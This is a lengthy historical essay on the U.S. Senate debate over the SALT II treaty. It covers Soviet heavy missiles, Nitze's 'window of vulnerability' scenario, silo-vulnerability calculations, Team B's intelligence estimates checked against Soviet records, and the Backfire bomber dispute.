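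The United States also had a legal way to add throw-weight. The MX was small enough to count as light, and the treaty allowed it up to ten warheads, as many as an SS-18. In principle, the United States could have replaced all 550 Minuteman IIIs, which carried 1,650 warheads, with MXs carrying 5,500. Schlesinger, who had argued for throw-weight limits more persistently than anyone else in the government, made a similar point after Vladivostok. He told Ford that the agreement did not permit the Soviets "to outclass us", because the United States could build the MX and increase its own throw-weight if necessary.

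This reply largely answers the claim that the ban on heavy missiles held the United States back. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that American missiles were too small in 1979. The MX was years from deployment, and Nitze was right when he told WGBH that promising to deploy a missile is quite different from being able to deploy it. But the treaty did not cause the delay, and rejecting it would not have sped up the MX.

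The cap on warheads was a better answer because it dealt directly with the fear that the Soviet Union would use its throw-weight to carry more warheads. A Minuteman III carried three warheads. A missile with eight times its throw-weight could in principle have carried 24 of the same size, but the treaty limited the SS-18 to ten, the number the Soviet Union had already tested on it. Across 308 missiles, that is a difference of 4,312 warheads, more than the 3,080 the heavy force could carry under the treaty. Soviet warheads were heavier than American ones, so the cap would have excluded fewer at first. It would have mattered more as Soviet designers learned to make warheads smaller, which the critics expected.

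The Soviet Union could still make some use of the spare lifting capacity, because the cap restricted the number of warheads but left room for each to be large. If an SS-18 used its full throw-weight for ten warheads, each could be about 2.4 times as heavy as one on a Minuteman III. The missile could also carry more decoys. The treaty therefore left the Soviet Union with a real advantage in the power of each warhead, but it blocked the use of throw-weight to carry more warheads, which would have added most to the threat.

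Defenders also objected that comparing ICBM throw-weight left out the weapons on which the United States relied most. *Negotiating Primacy* reports American estimates for 1980 that put 75 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads on ICBMs and 20 per cent on submarines. The same estimates put 24 per cent of American warheads on ICBMs, 50 per cent on submarines and most of the rest on bombers.

Senator Charles Mathias, a Republican supporter of SALT, accepted that the Soviet Union was clearly superior in ICBM throw-weight. But in an article reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT Pros & Cons for Doves*, he wrote that citing only this advantage gave a skewed impression, as did citing only the American lead in warheads. He was right on both counts, and few people on either side were so even-handed.

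Schlesinger answered that only ICBMs could do certain things, telling the National Security Council that they were the basis of any attack on the enemy's weapons and of any limited, carefully chosen strike. This is a good reason to compare ICBMs when asking which country could better attack the other's silos. But it would be odd to judge the overall balance without counting the three-quarters of American warheads that were at sea or on aircraft.

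Putting so much of its force into large missiles in fixed silos also created a risk for the Soviet Union. If American missiles became accurate enough to destroy silos, one hit on an SS-18 could eliminate ten warheads. The heavy missiles were therefore most useful to the Soviet Union if it fired first, and especially vulnerable if it waited. That made them dangerous in a crisis, which is a good reason to want fewer of them, but it also makes them hard to treat as a simple measure of Soviet superiority.

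### Unused rights and expiring limits

The United States had no plans for heavy missiles, but Nitze still objected to the difference in rights. He told WGBH that both countries should have the same rights under a treaty, and that it was unwise to give the Soviet Union one that the United States did not have. Even if unused, a right to 308 heavy missiles would also have given the United States something to offer in return for Soviet reductions.

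The Soviet leaders seem to have thought that unused rights had some value. In October 1974 Brezhnev was willing to let the United States have the right to 2,400 launchers in 1985, but only if it agreed not to build up to that number. However, an increase to 2,400 was more believable than a heavy missile build-up, because the United States already had about 2,200 launchers and bombers, whereas it had no heavy missile programme and its generals did not want one.

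In 1973, two of Kissinger's advisers, Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, warned against relying on "paper programs that are no more than a gleam in the Pentagon eye". They wrote that American leverage came mostly from weapons programs that were actually under way. If they were right, an equal right to heavy missiles would have made the treaty look fairer but given the United States little leverage in the next negotiation.

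The opponents also answered that the cap on warheads would end with the treaty in 1985, while the missiles and their throw-weight would remain. They were legally correct, since the Soviet Union would have been free to start testing SS-18s with more than ten warheads on 1 January 1986. But it would have been equally free to do so in 1979 if the Senate had rejected the treaty, so this was an argument for a longer treaty rather than for no treaty. The limits on American weapons would also have expired at the end of 1985.

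Neither country ratified SALT II, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. When they signed START in 1991, they still counted ten warheads on each Soviet heavy missile. The sudden increase that critics feared had not come, even though the cap had never been legally binding. The fear may still have been reasonable in 1979. The Soviet Union may have held back because negotiations continued, or because it saw no use for more warheads.

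### Whether a better bargain was available

START required the Soviet Union to reduce its heavy missiles to 154, with 1,540 warheads, over seven years. It also limited the total throw-weight of each side's ballistic missiles to 3,600 metric tons, a little over half of what the Soviet Union then had. The heavy missile limit was very close to what the United States had asked for in March 1977, which shows that large cuts were possible. Opponents of SALT II could reasonably say that American negotiators had given up on them too soon.

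Some of the treaty's critics on the left had also wanted it renegotiated. *SALT Pros & Cons for Doves*, a newsletter published in February 1979, set out the case for having the Senate send the agreement back and ask for deeper reductions. It argued that the hawks' new concern about Soviet missiles had made a coalition for real disarmament possible, and that both governments had strong reasons to keep talking even if the Senate refused its consent. But it acknowledged that it was apparently the Russians who had objected to reductions in the last round.

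The evidence about how Moscow would have responded is mixed. Senator Jake Garn, whom Barlow cites, said that Georgi Arbatov, the leading Soviet specialist on the United States, had predicted the Soviets would scream and then return to the talks because it was in their interest. In *Newsweek*, however, Arbatov warned that if the treaty was not ratified, his countrymen would conclude that they could not do serious business with the Americans. He had an obvious reason to say that in an American magazine during the debate. But the account of his private remark comes from Garn, an opponent of the treaty, and the Soviets could have returned to the talks without agreeing to give up half their heavy missiles.

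Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, was more pessimistic. In testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), he said that amendments requiring renegotiation would at best reopen issues already settled in America's favour, and that at worst the Soviets would refuse to discuss changes. Brezhnev had essentially said in Vienna that they would refuse, and Toon, who had been there, thought this was one of the times to take a Soviet statement at face value. Toon represented the administration, but he had publicly withheld judgement on the treaty until he was satisfied that the United States could detect serious violations.

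Toon's view also fits the earlier record better. In 1974 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for equal throw-weight on missiles with MIRVs, and in 1977 it rejected the cut to 150. In the summer of 1979 the United States had little new to offer or threaten that might have changed the Soviet answer. The MX was the obvious candidate, but it was still in development, and Odeen and Sonnenfeldt had warned against overrating that sort of leverage.

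By 1991 the United States had deployed the MX and the Trident II, a much more accurate submarine missile, which put Soviet silos in greater danger. It had also begun a large missile defence programme. The Soviet economy was failing, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted better relations with the West. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that START was a victory for the American position, because it cut the Soviet weapons that most worried Washington and left advanced American ones relatively unrestricted. Nitze told WGBH that some of his Soviet friends deeply regretted turning down Vance's offer, which would have stopped those American improvements.

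This suggests that the opponents were right about the value of pressure but wrong about what the Senate could get in 1979. SALT II would have allowed the United States to develop both the MX and the Trident II, so the country could have ratified it without losing its later leverage. Even START, which gave the United States most of what it had wanted on heavy missiles, left the Soviet Union with 154 of them and the United States with none.

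## The window of vulnerability

The 308 heavy missiles worried critics mainly because they might make possible a counterforce strike, a nuclear attack on the other side's weapons instead of its cities. If Soviet missiles became accurate enough, a fraction of them could destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. Critics expected the Soviet Union to gain this ability in the early 1980s, but they did not expect the United States to have the new missiles that would restore the balance until the middle of the decade or later. They called the years in between the "window of vulnerability".

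### Nitze's scenario

Nitze made the argument in two articles in 1976. Congress reprinted the first, his January article in *Foreign Affairs*, in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976). The second, "Deterring Our Deterrent", appeared in *Foreign Policy* the following winter. The scenario depends on four premises:

1. Soviet ICBMs could destroy most American ICBMs in their silos and leave the Soviet Union with a large reserve.
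2. The United States would then have only submarine missiles and bombers, which could destroy cities but not the remaining Soviet missiles.
3. A president would not attack Soviet cities, because the Soviet reserve could destroy American cities in reply.
4. Leaders on both sides would know all this in advance, so Moscow could coerce the United States without firing anything.

Nitze did not predict that the Soviet Union would attack, and *The Nitze Scenario* describes the chance that a president would surrender as extraordinarily slim. He worried more about what leaders would do in earlier crises. He thought Soviet leaders would take more risks around the world if they believed a president feared another Cuban missile crisis with the outcome reversed.

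SALT II did not rule out the first step. Nitze complained to WGBH that the treaty had equal ceilings but limited neither throw-weight nor accuracy. He was right about accuracy, but in the 1976 article he had called accuracy inherently difficult to verify, so a treaty could hardly have limited it directly. He wanted to limit throw-weight instead and suggested a ceiling of 50 SS-18s and 500 of the next largest missiles, the SS-17 and SS-19.

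Nitze's limits would not have protected the silos either. An SS-17 carried four warheads and an SS-19 six, so the Soviet Union could still have had between 2,500 and 3,500 warheads on these missiles, enough to aim two at each of the 1,054 American silos. The limits would, however, have left the Soviet Union with a much smaller reserve after the attack, which matters for the later steps of the scenario.

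### Measuring what would be left

Nitze wanted to know which side would be stronger after the first exchange, not before it. His measure, which became known as "residual potential", was the combined throw-weight of the launchers each side would have left.

T. K. Jones, who had been Nitze's technical adviser at the SALT talks, did the calculations for the *Foreign Affairs* article. He assumed that the Soviet Union attacked American forces first, and that the United States then aimed to destroy as much of the remaining Soviet throw-weight as possible. He allowed for the number, power, accuracy and reliability of each side's warheads, and for how well the targets could withstand a blast, then added up the throw-weight each side had left. He counted each B-52 as 10,000 pounds of throw-weight and each B-1, a bomber still in development, as about 19,000. He included only the bombers on alert, which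 he put at 40 per cent of the B-52s and 60 per cent of the B-1s, and reduced the total again for Soviet air defences. His charts showed an enormous Soviet lead within a decade.

Nitze argued that throw-weight was the right measure after a nuclear exchange because nearly all the remaining targets would be "soft", meaning easy to destroy with blast, so accuracy would no longer matter much. Jan Lodal, a former member of Kissinger's staff, replied in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1976 with an article subtitled "An Alternative View". Their disagreement over throw-weight became a standard reference in the debate.

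The measure is flawed because a light warhead can destroy a soft target. Most American missile warheads were on Poseidon submarine missiles, and Nitze told the Joint Committee on Defense Production that each had less than twice the "equivalent megatonnage" of the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Such a warhead adds very little to total throw-weight, but it can destroy the centre of a city. The United States could therefore be far behind in residual potential and still devastate the Soviet Union.

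*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), an article on Soviet missile forces, reports that in December 1980 CIA analysts estimated that the surviving submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70 per cent of Soviet "economic value". American intelligence estimates nevertheless included residual potential from about 1976 until analysts dropped it in 1981.

By the late 1970s, discussions of the strategic balance often assumed that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own 1,400, according to the political scientist Warner Schilling, whom Podvig quotes. The number 210 makes sense if the missiles are SS-18s with ten warheads each, because they would carry 2,100 warheads, almost exactly two for each of the 1,054 American silos. After such an attack, the Soviet Union would have 1,190 ICBMs left and the United States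 would have about 105.

### Whether two warheads could destroy a silo

The figure of 90 per cent depends on how powerful the warheads are, how hard the silos are, how many warheads work and how close they land to their targets. Engineers express accuracy as circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the warheads will land.

The first step is to find how close a warhead must explode. Podvig's model assumes that a Minuteman silo fails at a blast pressure of 1,500 pounds per square inch (psi). The physicist Harold Brode published a widely used formula for the pressure from an explosion at ground level, which in metric units is roughly

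P = 93(Y/R³) + 32√(Y/R³),

where P is the pressure in psi, Y is the power of the warhead in megatons and R is the distance in kilometres. For a warhead of 0.5 megatons, the pressure reaches 1,500 psi at about 324 metres. This distance is the lethal radius.

The chance that a working warhead lands inside the lethal radius is 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius/CEP)²). If the two distances are equal, the chance is one half, because CEP is the radius within which half of warheads land. Podvig assumes that 85 per cent of warheads work and that the first explosion does not interfere with the second warhead. The results for two warheads per silo are as follows.

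| CEP | Chance that one working warhead destroys the silo | Chance that two warheads at 85 per cent reliability destroy it | Survivors out of 1,000 silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | 78% | 88% | About 120 |
| 280 m | 60% | 76% | About 240 |
| 370 m | 41% | 58% | About 420 |

The first two rows use the best and worst accuracy that American intelligence attributed to the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s. Their results are very close to the official 1981 estimate, which gave the Soviet Union a 75 to 80 per cent chance of destroying each silo then and about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. The last row uses the accuracy figure for the improved SS-18 from Soviet documents. A difference of 150 metres in accuracy more than triples the number of American missiles that survive.

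The hardness of the silo matters less. If it could withstand 2,000 psi, a third more than Podvig assumes, the three results would fall to 84, 70 and 51 per cent. Reliability matters more than hardness. If only half the Soviet warheads worked, a CEP of 280 metres would give 51 per cent instead of 76. Warnke, Carter's first chief negotiator, told WGBH that perhaps half would miss or malfunction. Nitze called this "nonsense" and said that Soviet systems were more reliable than that. Warnke offered no evidence and probably underestimated Soviet engineering.

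### An attack that nobody had tried

All these calculations treat the attack as many separate shots whose results average out. But a real attack would have had many sources of error that affected every missile at once. The Soviet Union test-fired its missiles from Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, to the Kamchatka peninsula in the Far East, about 6,300 kilometres away. The American silos were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres from the Soviet ones, along a different path. If the guidance systems had a small consistent error on that path, hundreds of warheads could have missed in the same direction.

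The second warhead might also fail, because the blast, radiation and debris from the first explosion could destroy it or throw it off course. Planners called this fratricide. The attacker could reduce the risk by leaving more time between the explosions, but that would give any surviving American missiles time to launch. Nobody could test how this would work across a thousand silos.

Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government on military technology, thought the United States could make the attack even harder at little cost. In a paper that the Joint Committee printed, he argued that Soviet warheads would need fuzes that set them off on contact. Fuzes that measured air pressure or drag could not judge height precisely enough at such speed, and the United States could jam those that used radar. Garwin proposed surrounding each silo with rows of thin steel rods, at a cost of about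 $60,000. An arriving warhead would probably hit a rod and break up before it exploded. He also suggested firing a curtain of steel pellets into its path, although he thought the 1972 treaty on missile defences would forbid this.

Garwin admitted that the Soviet Union could use earlier explosions to clear the rods away, and his devices, like the attack, were untested. But each one would have forced Soviet planners to use more warheads or accept more uncertainty. Rods at all 1,000 Minuteman silos would have cost $60 million, a small fraction of the price of a new missile force.

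The attack might still have succeeded, and it could have done better than calculated if the errors happened to be small. But the scenario depends on Soviet leaders being confident of success, because a failed attack would have left them facing hundreds of American missiles as well as the submarines and bombers.

### What a president could do

The scenario also assumes that the American missiles would still be in their silos when the Soviet warheads arrived. A Soviet ICBM took about half an hour to reach the United States, and American satellites could detect a mass launch within minutes. The president could therefore order the Minutemen to launch before they were hit. This policy, known as launch on warning, was seriously dangerous because a false alarm could start a war. The United States had good reason not to rely on it, but Soviet planners still could not assume that the president would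 wait.

Soviet officers do not seem to have expected the president to wait. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reproduces a 1995 study that the contractor BDM made for the Pentagon. Former Soviet officials told BDM that the high command had concluded the American missiles were meant for a first strike, because their silos looked poorly protected and stood close together. Commanders who believed this would probably not have risked an attack that depended on the missiles still being in their silos.

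Nitze himself told WGBH that it would be difficult to destroy the bombers and the ICBMs together, because an attack on the bomber bases would alert the ICBM force and give the president the option of firing it, while an attack on the ICBMs would give the bombers time to take off. He thought the United States would be in great danger if the Soviets could concentrate on the ICBMs alone. But the alert bombers would escape such an attack, and the submarines at sea would be safe in either case.

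Nitze had good support for his claim that the surviving American weapons could not destroy the remaining Soviet missiles. According to the Department of Defense history, Schlesinger dismissed Poseidon as "not a very good weapon" for attacking silos. The silos might also be empty by the time the bombers arrived.

A president could still have attacked targets other than cities. Airfields, ports, army bases and much of the Soviet command system were also soft targets. Nitze had used the softness of the remaining targets to justify measuring throw-weight, but it also meant that American submarines could attack many of them. Some were in or near cities, so the attacks would still have killed a great many people, but a president would have had more choices than surrendering or destroying Moscow. The 1981 intelligence estimate also implied that more than 200 Minuteman missiles would survive.

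The attack would also have killed many American civilians. In September 1974 Schlesinger told Congress that a Soviet attack with a single one-megaton warhead per silo might kill 800,000 people. According to Garwin's paper, later official studies with more realistic assumptions put the figure between 3.5 million and 22 million. An attack with 2,100 half-megaton warheads would have had about the same total explosive power as the one Schlesinger described. A president who had just lost several million citizens might well have seen little point in restraint.

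Nitze answered that destroying Soviet cities would still be pointless if it led to the destruction of American ones. He wrote that threatening to destroy them rested on the belief that the United States would act "irrationally and in revenge". This objection is a serious problem for any policy of nuclear retaliation. But deterrence works if the other side's leaders think there is a fair chance of retaliation, and Soviet leaders could not rule out that the president would retaliate.

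If losing his missiles would make it irrational for an American president to destroy Soviet cities, the same should be true of a Soviet leader and American cities. Nitze needed a reason to think that the Soviet threat was more believable than the American one, and he found it in Soviet civil defence and in what he took to be the Soviet view of nuclear war. He wrote that the Soviet Union spent about $1 billion a year on civil defence, against $80 million in the United States, and that a Soviet manual predicted the deaths of only 3 or 4 per cent of the population. He accepted that the Soviets might be overestimating how well their preparations would work, but thought they believed their country could survive.

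Past crises give little support to Nitze's claim about coercion, and he later qualified it himself. He told WGBH that the relationship between superiority and behaviour was not direct, because the weaker side knows it must show more courage. But he thought there was a "breaking point" at which a very inferior country would no longer consider escalating. He did not say where that point was, so the prediction is very difficult to test.

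### Shelters for the MX

To protect the missiles, Nitze proposed in the January 1976 article building a large number of cheap shelters and moving a smaller number of missiles among them at random. The Soviet Union would not know which shelters were occupied, so it would have to attack them all.

The Carter administration adopted the idea for the MX, and in September 1979 it planned to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters. The Soviet Union would have needed 9,200 warheads to aim two at each shelter. SALT II limited it to 820 ICBMs with MIRVs, of which 308 could have ten warheads. If all the others were SS-19s with six, the total would be 6,152, about 3,000 too few. Brown thought that without a treaty the Soviet Union could have 10,000, enough for two per shelter.

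The shelters would therefore have worked much better with the treaty than without it. This is awkward for the opponents, whose most detailed warning was about the vulnerability of American missiles. But the treaty would have expired before the United States could finish the shelters, so the plan also needed a new agreement.

Nitze thought the treaty prohibited the plan. He argued that moving an MX to a different shelter amounted to replacing its launcher, which would break the ban on new fixed launchers. Carter and Vance said they had never doubted that the plan was legal. Nitze admitted to WGBH that the treaty referred to launchers, not silos. This helped Carter and Vance's case, because a launcher that moves with the missile is not a new one in every shelter. This was a real dispute over legal interpretation, which the Senate could have asked the administration to settle with Moscow before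 approving the treaty.

President Ronald Reagan, who had belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, abandoned the shelters in 1981. Two years later, a commission under Brent Scowcroft, Ford's former national security adviser, looked for another way to base the MX. According to Podvig, the commission reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible and recommended putting the new missiles in existing Minuteman silos.

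The commission did not need to find that the silos were safe, because a disarming attack has to eliminate the submarines and bombers as well as the ICBMs. But its recommendation to put the MX in Minuteman silos was hard to reconcile with Nitze's scenario. An MX had over three times as many warheads as a Minuteman III, so the Soviet Union would gain more by destroying a silo that held one. If officials had still believed that the silos created an urgent danger, they would hardly have put their most valuable missile in them.

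WGBH's interviewer asked Nitze why he and about fifty other members of the Committee had talked less about the problem after they joined the Reagan administration. He replied that his interest had not slackened "one bit", and that the difficulty was finding a solution Congress would approve.

### Team B and the intelligence estimates

Whether the window existed depended largely on intelligence estimates, and these changed in 1976. CIA director George H. W. Bush let Team B, the panel on which Nitze served, examine the same raw intelligence as the government's own analysts. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired the panel and wrote its report, which reached the press soon after Carter's election.

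Before Team B, the agencies agreed that the first Soviet missiles with MIRVs had a CEP of about 470 metres at best. They thought the Soviet Union could reach 280 metres with the next generation, in the early 1980s. On those figures, the Soviet Union probably could not have destroyed most American silos until the middle or end of the decade. Team B challenged the accuracy estimates, and after 1976 the agencies generally assumed about 400 metres for the existing missiles.

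Podvig considers this change too small to matter by itself. But in October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. American analysts apparently took these for the generation they had not expected until the early or mid-1980s, and estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 metres. Together, the two changes moved the predicted danger several years earlier, to just when the Senate was due to consider SALT II.

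Team B also influenced the estimates of Soviet intentions. An early 1978 intelligence estimate concluded that Moscow aimed to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". Pipes had made a similar argument in the magazine *Commentary* in July 1977. He argued that Soviet leaders did not accept that nuclear war would be suicide for both sides, and that they believed the country with better preparations and strategy could win and survive as a society.

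A former White House adviser to President Eisenhower disputed this in The New York Review of Books as the SALT II negotiations were ending. He cited two specialists on the Soviet Union, George Kennan and Raymond Garthoff, who thought the confident statements in Soviet publications were largely domestic propaganda. He also argued that the people raising the alarm had been wrong before. Nitze had taken part in a secret 1957 study, the Gaither Report, which the adviser said had predicted up to 150 Soviet ICBMs by 1959; the Soviet Union had about six at the end of 1960.

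Nitze had defended the Gaither Report before the Joint Committee in 1976, saying it had predicted the first operational Soviet ICBMs for 1959 and that they arrived in 1960. This was a fair point about the date, but it did not address the number of missiles. But the adviser conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated how quickly the Soviets were building silos in the late 1960s. Team B therefore had some reason to think the agencies could be too relaxed.

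### What the Soviet records showed

The best evidence on whether Team B was right comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for defence industry from 1974 to 1990. His collection at the Hoover Institution includes notes he took at the time and copies of official documents. Podvig used it to compare American estimates with Soviet data.

| Soviet ICBMs | American estimate of CEP | CEP in the Soviet documents |
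|---|---|---|
| First generation with MIRVs | 470 m, later about 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

Team B had therefore enlarged an existing error, because the agencies had already overestimated the accuracy of the first missiles. At a CEP of 650 to 700 metres, an attack with two 0.4-megaton warheads per silo would have destroyed only about a fifth of the silos. The Soviet Union reached 220 metres only with missiles that it decided to develop in 1983 and deployed in 1987 and 1988. In 1985 American analysts changed their figure for the SS-19 from about 220 metres to about 390, which was within the range in the Soviet documents.

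The number of Soviet missiles was another reason to doubt an early attack. In 1979 the Soviet Union had 60 improved SS-18s, with 600 warheads. It did not have enough of these warheads to aim two at each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos until 1982.

Podvig concludes that Soviet ICBMs never had the ability to destroy most of the Minuteman force. This is slightly stronger than the simple calculation allows, since a CEP of 370 metres gives 58 per cent destroyed. But that calculation assumes no fratricide, and the Soviet accuracy figures came from tests over a shorter distance than a real attack. If errors grew in proportion to distance, the CEP would be about 500 metres over 8,500 kilometres, and the share destroyed would fall to 38 per cent. Podvig's more cautious conclusion, that it took the Soviet Union until 1991 to barely reach the capability American intelligence had attributed to it ten years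 earlier, is easier to defend.

American analysts also overestimated the hardness of Soviet silos, putting it at 5,000 psi and in some cases at 15,000 to 25,000. In 1979 the hardest Soviet silos were built to withstand 1,500 psi, and only 24 per cent of the total met that standard. Another 41 per cent could withstand no more than 150 psi. By 1985 the hardest silos still made up only 31 per cent of the total.

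This matters for residual potential because the Soviet reserve had to survive an American attack. In 1978 American analysts estimated that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive one, and projected that by 1988 only 17 of 1,000 American missiles would survive a Soviet attack. From the Soviet data, Podvig estimates that about 300 Soviet ICBMs would have been available in 1979, and that this number would decline as the United States introduced more accurate missiles. The Soviet reserve would still have been dangerous, but much smaller than Nitze feared.

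American forecasts of Soviet ICBM warhead numbers had a mixed record. Around 1970, the Soviet Union planned to reach 6,200 to 6,500 warheads by the early 1980s and then stop. The highest American forecast, in 1974, was 14,000 by the mid-1980s. Forecasts from 1975 to 1979 ranged from 6,500 to 9,000, so the lower end was about right. In 1981 and 1982, analysts predicted about 10,000 by 1988, assuming Moscow would ignore SALT II.

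The treaty's cap on warheads per missile may also have prevented the Soviet Union from deploying missiles with many more warheads. The documents show that before SALT II, Soviet designers considered versions of the SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads and of the SS-19 with 18. If all 308 heavy missiles had carried 38, they would have had 11,704 warheads instead of 3,080. Podvig calls the cap a success for arms control but adds that the designers may have realised that such missiles were impractical.

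Podvig argues that the Soviet Union built its new force mainly to retaliate. After an internal debate participants called the "small civil war", its leaders decided around 1970 to put missiles with several warheads in harder silos. They required the missiles to be able to launch two and a half to three minutes after an attack on the silo. They also spent heavily on harder-to-find mobile missiles, on protecting electronics from radiation, and on systems that could relay orders during an attack.

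Much of this evidence is less decisive than Podvig suggests. In Nitze's scenario, the Soviet Union must be able to strike first and still keep a reserve safe from American retaliation, and protected missiles would help it do that. Podvig also describes accuracy as a main goal of the improved missiles but a low priority for the programme as a whole. His best evidence is that the Soviet government tested a warhead that could steer itself to its target between 1978 and 1980, then shelved the project until 1984. A country that wanted above all to destroy American silos would have had good reason to continue.

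Accounts in the BDM interviews do not fit Pipes's description of Soviet leaders who thought they could win a nuclear war. Former officials described a 1968 Defence Ministry study that found the Soviet Union could not win even if it struck first. In 1972 the leadership took part in an exercise in which an American attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of industrial capacity. A general recalled that when officers asked Brezhnev to press a button, he trembled and asked whether it was really an exercise.

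The interviews still suggest that the Soviet Union was dangerous. According to Burr and Savranskaya, former officials said that Moscow had sought superiority in ICBMs because it thought the United States was trying to stay ahead. Soviet commanders also kept the option of striking first if they saw the United States preparing to attack, until Brezhnev renounced that option in 1980. Such a strike differs from Nitze's scenario, in which Moscow chooses the moment, but it would have been just as dangerous in a crisis.

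Many interviewees blamed the size of the build-up on the defence industry, which they said produced more missiles than the armed forces wanted. Andrew Marshall, whose Pentagon office had paid for the study, was not entirely persuaded. Retired officers had an interest in blaming the industry, and they were recalling decisions from ten or twenty years earlier. Kataev's papers do not depend on recollection, but he collected them from inside the defence industry and they cover only some of its programmes. They are therefore much better evidence of how accurate the missiles were than of what the leaders would have done with them.

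## What the limits left out and whether cheating could be seen

Podvig could check American estimates against Soviet documents decades later, but the senators of 1979 had to rely on what the treaty counted and what American intelligence could observe. Opponents complained that the treaty left out important Soviet weapons, and that the United States could not reliably check the weapons it did cover. The strategist Edward Luttwak, whom Barlow quotes on both points, treated them as one complaint, as many critics did. They are separate, though, since American intelligence could count very well the bomber that critics most wanted to include.

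### The Backfire bomber

The Backfire was a swing-wing bomber that the Soviet air force and navy began deploying in 1974. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980) calls it the best Soviet aircraft for low-level attacks on Western Europe and on ships. It weighed more than twice as much as the American FB-111 bomber and nearly two-thirds as much as the B-1. The dispute was over whether it could also bomb the United States.

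Croker gives the Backfire a combat radius of more than 2,500 nautical miles, which is how far it could fly at high altitude and still return without refuelling. With that radius, a Backfire from Anadyr, near the Bering Strait, could have reached Seattle, about 2,150 nautical miles away, and flown home. But American analysts disagreed about its range. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), estimates of the total distance it could fly ran from 3,500 to 6,000 miles, and at the lower end it could not have made the round trip. Donald Rumsfeld, Ford's second Secretary of Defense, pointed out that it could reach almost any American target if the crew flew one way and landed in a third country.

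The Backfire could also refuel in the air, which would have extended its range much further. American negotiators did not press this point in 1975, because American bombers depended heavily on refuelling and Washington wanted to keep its own tankers out of the talks.

Kissinger told reporters after the Vladivostok summit that neither the Backfire nor the FB-111 would count as a heavy bomber. Jackson objected, and Schlesinger spent seven hours at the Pentagon questioning experts who insisted that the Backfire was a heavy bomber. Schlesinger told the American delegation that he did not expect to win the point, "but try it anyway." In March 1975 the delegation proposed a text that counted the Backfire. The chief negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, soon concluded that the Soviets would never agree, because they would have had to retire another weapon for every Backfire.

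According to the data that the two governments exchanged at Vienna, published by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), the Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and heavy bombers, so the final ceiling of 2,250 required it to cut 254. By the end of 1985 it could also have had about 325 Backfires. Counting them all toward the ceiling would have more than doubled the required cut.

Instead, Carter accepted an assurance outside the treaty. On 16 June 1979 Brezhnev handed him a written statement that described the Backfire as a medium-range bomber. In it he promised not to increase the bomber's rate of production or give it the ability to strike the United States, including by refuelling it in flight. Brezhnev confirmed orally that production would not exceed 30 a year, and Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential to the treaty.

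The CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983) reports that the Soviet Union built 122 new Backfires in the four years after the statement, two more than the promised rate allowed, and no more than 31 in any year. Analysts had counted the aircraft in reconnaissance photographs because some intelligence officials suspected that the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit. The limit was generous, since the factory had produced only 22 in the year before the statement, probably because it was preparing to build a new model.

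### American weapons outside the count

Defenders replied that the treaty also left out American aircraft that could reach the Soviet Union. At the start of SALT I, the Soviets had wanted to define as "strategic" any weapon that could hit the other side's homeland, wherever it was based. That would have included American fighter-bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers. The Soviets also claimed that British and French missile submarines should count towards the American total. The Heritage Foundation acknowledged a widespread view that the United States had exempted the Backfire to persuade the Soviets to drop their demand to count the American aircraft.

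The FB-111 is the fairest comparison with the Backfire, because it was also a medium bomber that needed refuelling for long missions. The United States had about 75 of them, far fewer than the eventual number of Backfires. The comparison with American aircraft in Europe is less straightforward, because those aircraft already faced a large Soviet force of medium-range missiles and bombers that the treaty did not count either. Defenders of the treaty who also set them against the Backfire were counting them twice.

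The exemption also troubled some Europeans. Laurence Martin, the British strategist, thought that tolerating the Backfire as long as it threatened only countries near the Soviet bloc diverted the danger towards America's allies. This was a serious objection to the treaty, but it had little to do with whether the United States was inferior.

### Stored missiles and the protocol

SALT II limited launchers, so a missile in a warehouse did not count. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, mocked this approach in *The SALT Process* (The New Yorker, 1979). He wrote that a launcher was a hole in the ground and "you could get hurt by falling into one", but that warheads killed people.

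The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could detect silos but not missiles stored in warehouses. The treaty text in the State Department's electronic archive barred each side from storing more than one missile per launcher at a launch site and from developing a system for reloading silos quickly. Away from launch sites, each side could keep as many spare missiles as it liked.

A large stockpile of missiles could have helped the Soviet Union in a long war or in a breakout (a sudden move beyond the treaty's limits). But a stored missile would have added little to the surprise attack that Nitze feared, because it could not be fired until it had a launcher. Reloading a silo would have meant bringing in and installing a very large missile after the war had begun, at a site the United States already knew.

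The treaty was stricter about stored bombers, which it counted. Many American B-52s were in storage, so the United States declared 2,283 launchers and bombers at Vienna, although Vance put its force below 2,250.

The treaty did not cover the Backfire, but the protocol limited an American weapon by barring both sides from deploying long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea until the end of 1981. According to the protocol's text, published by the Federation of American Scientists, both sides could keep testing these missiles as long as none carried several separately aimed warheads.

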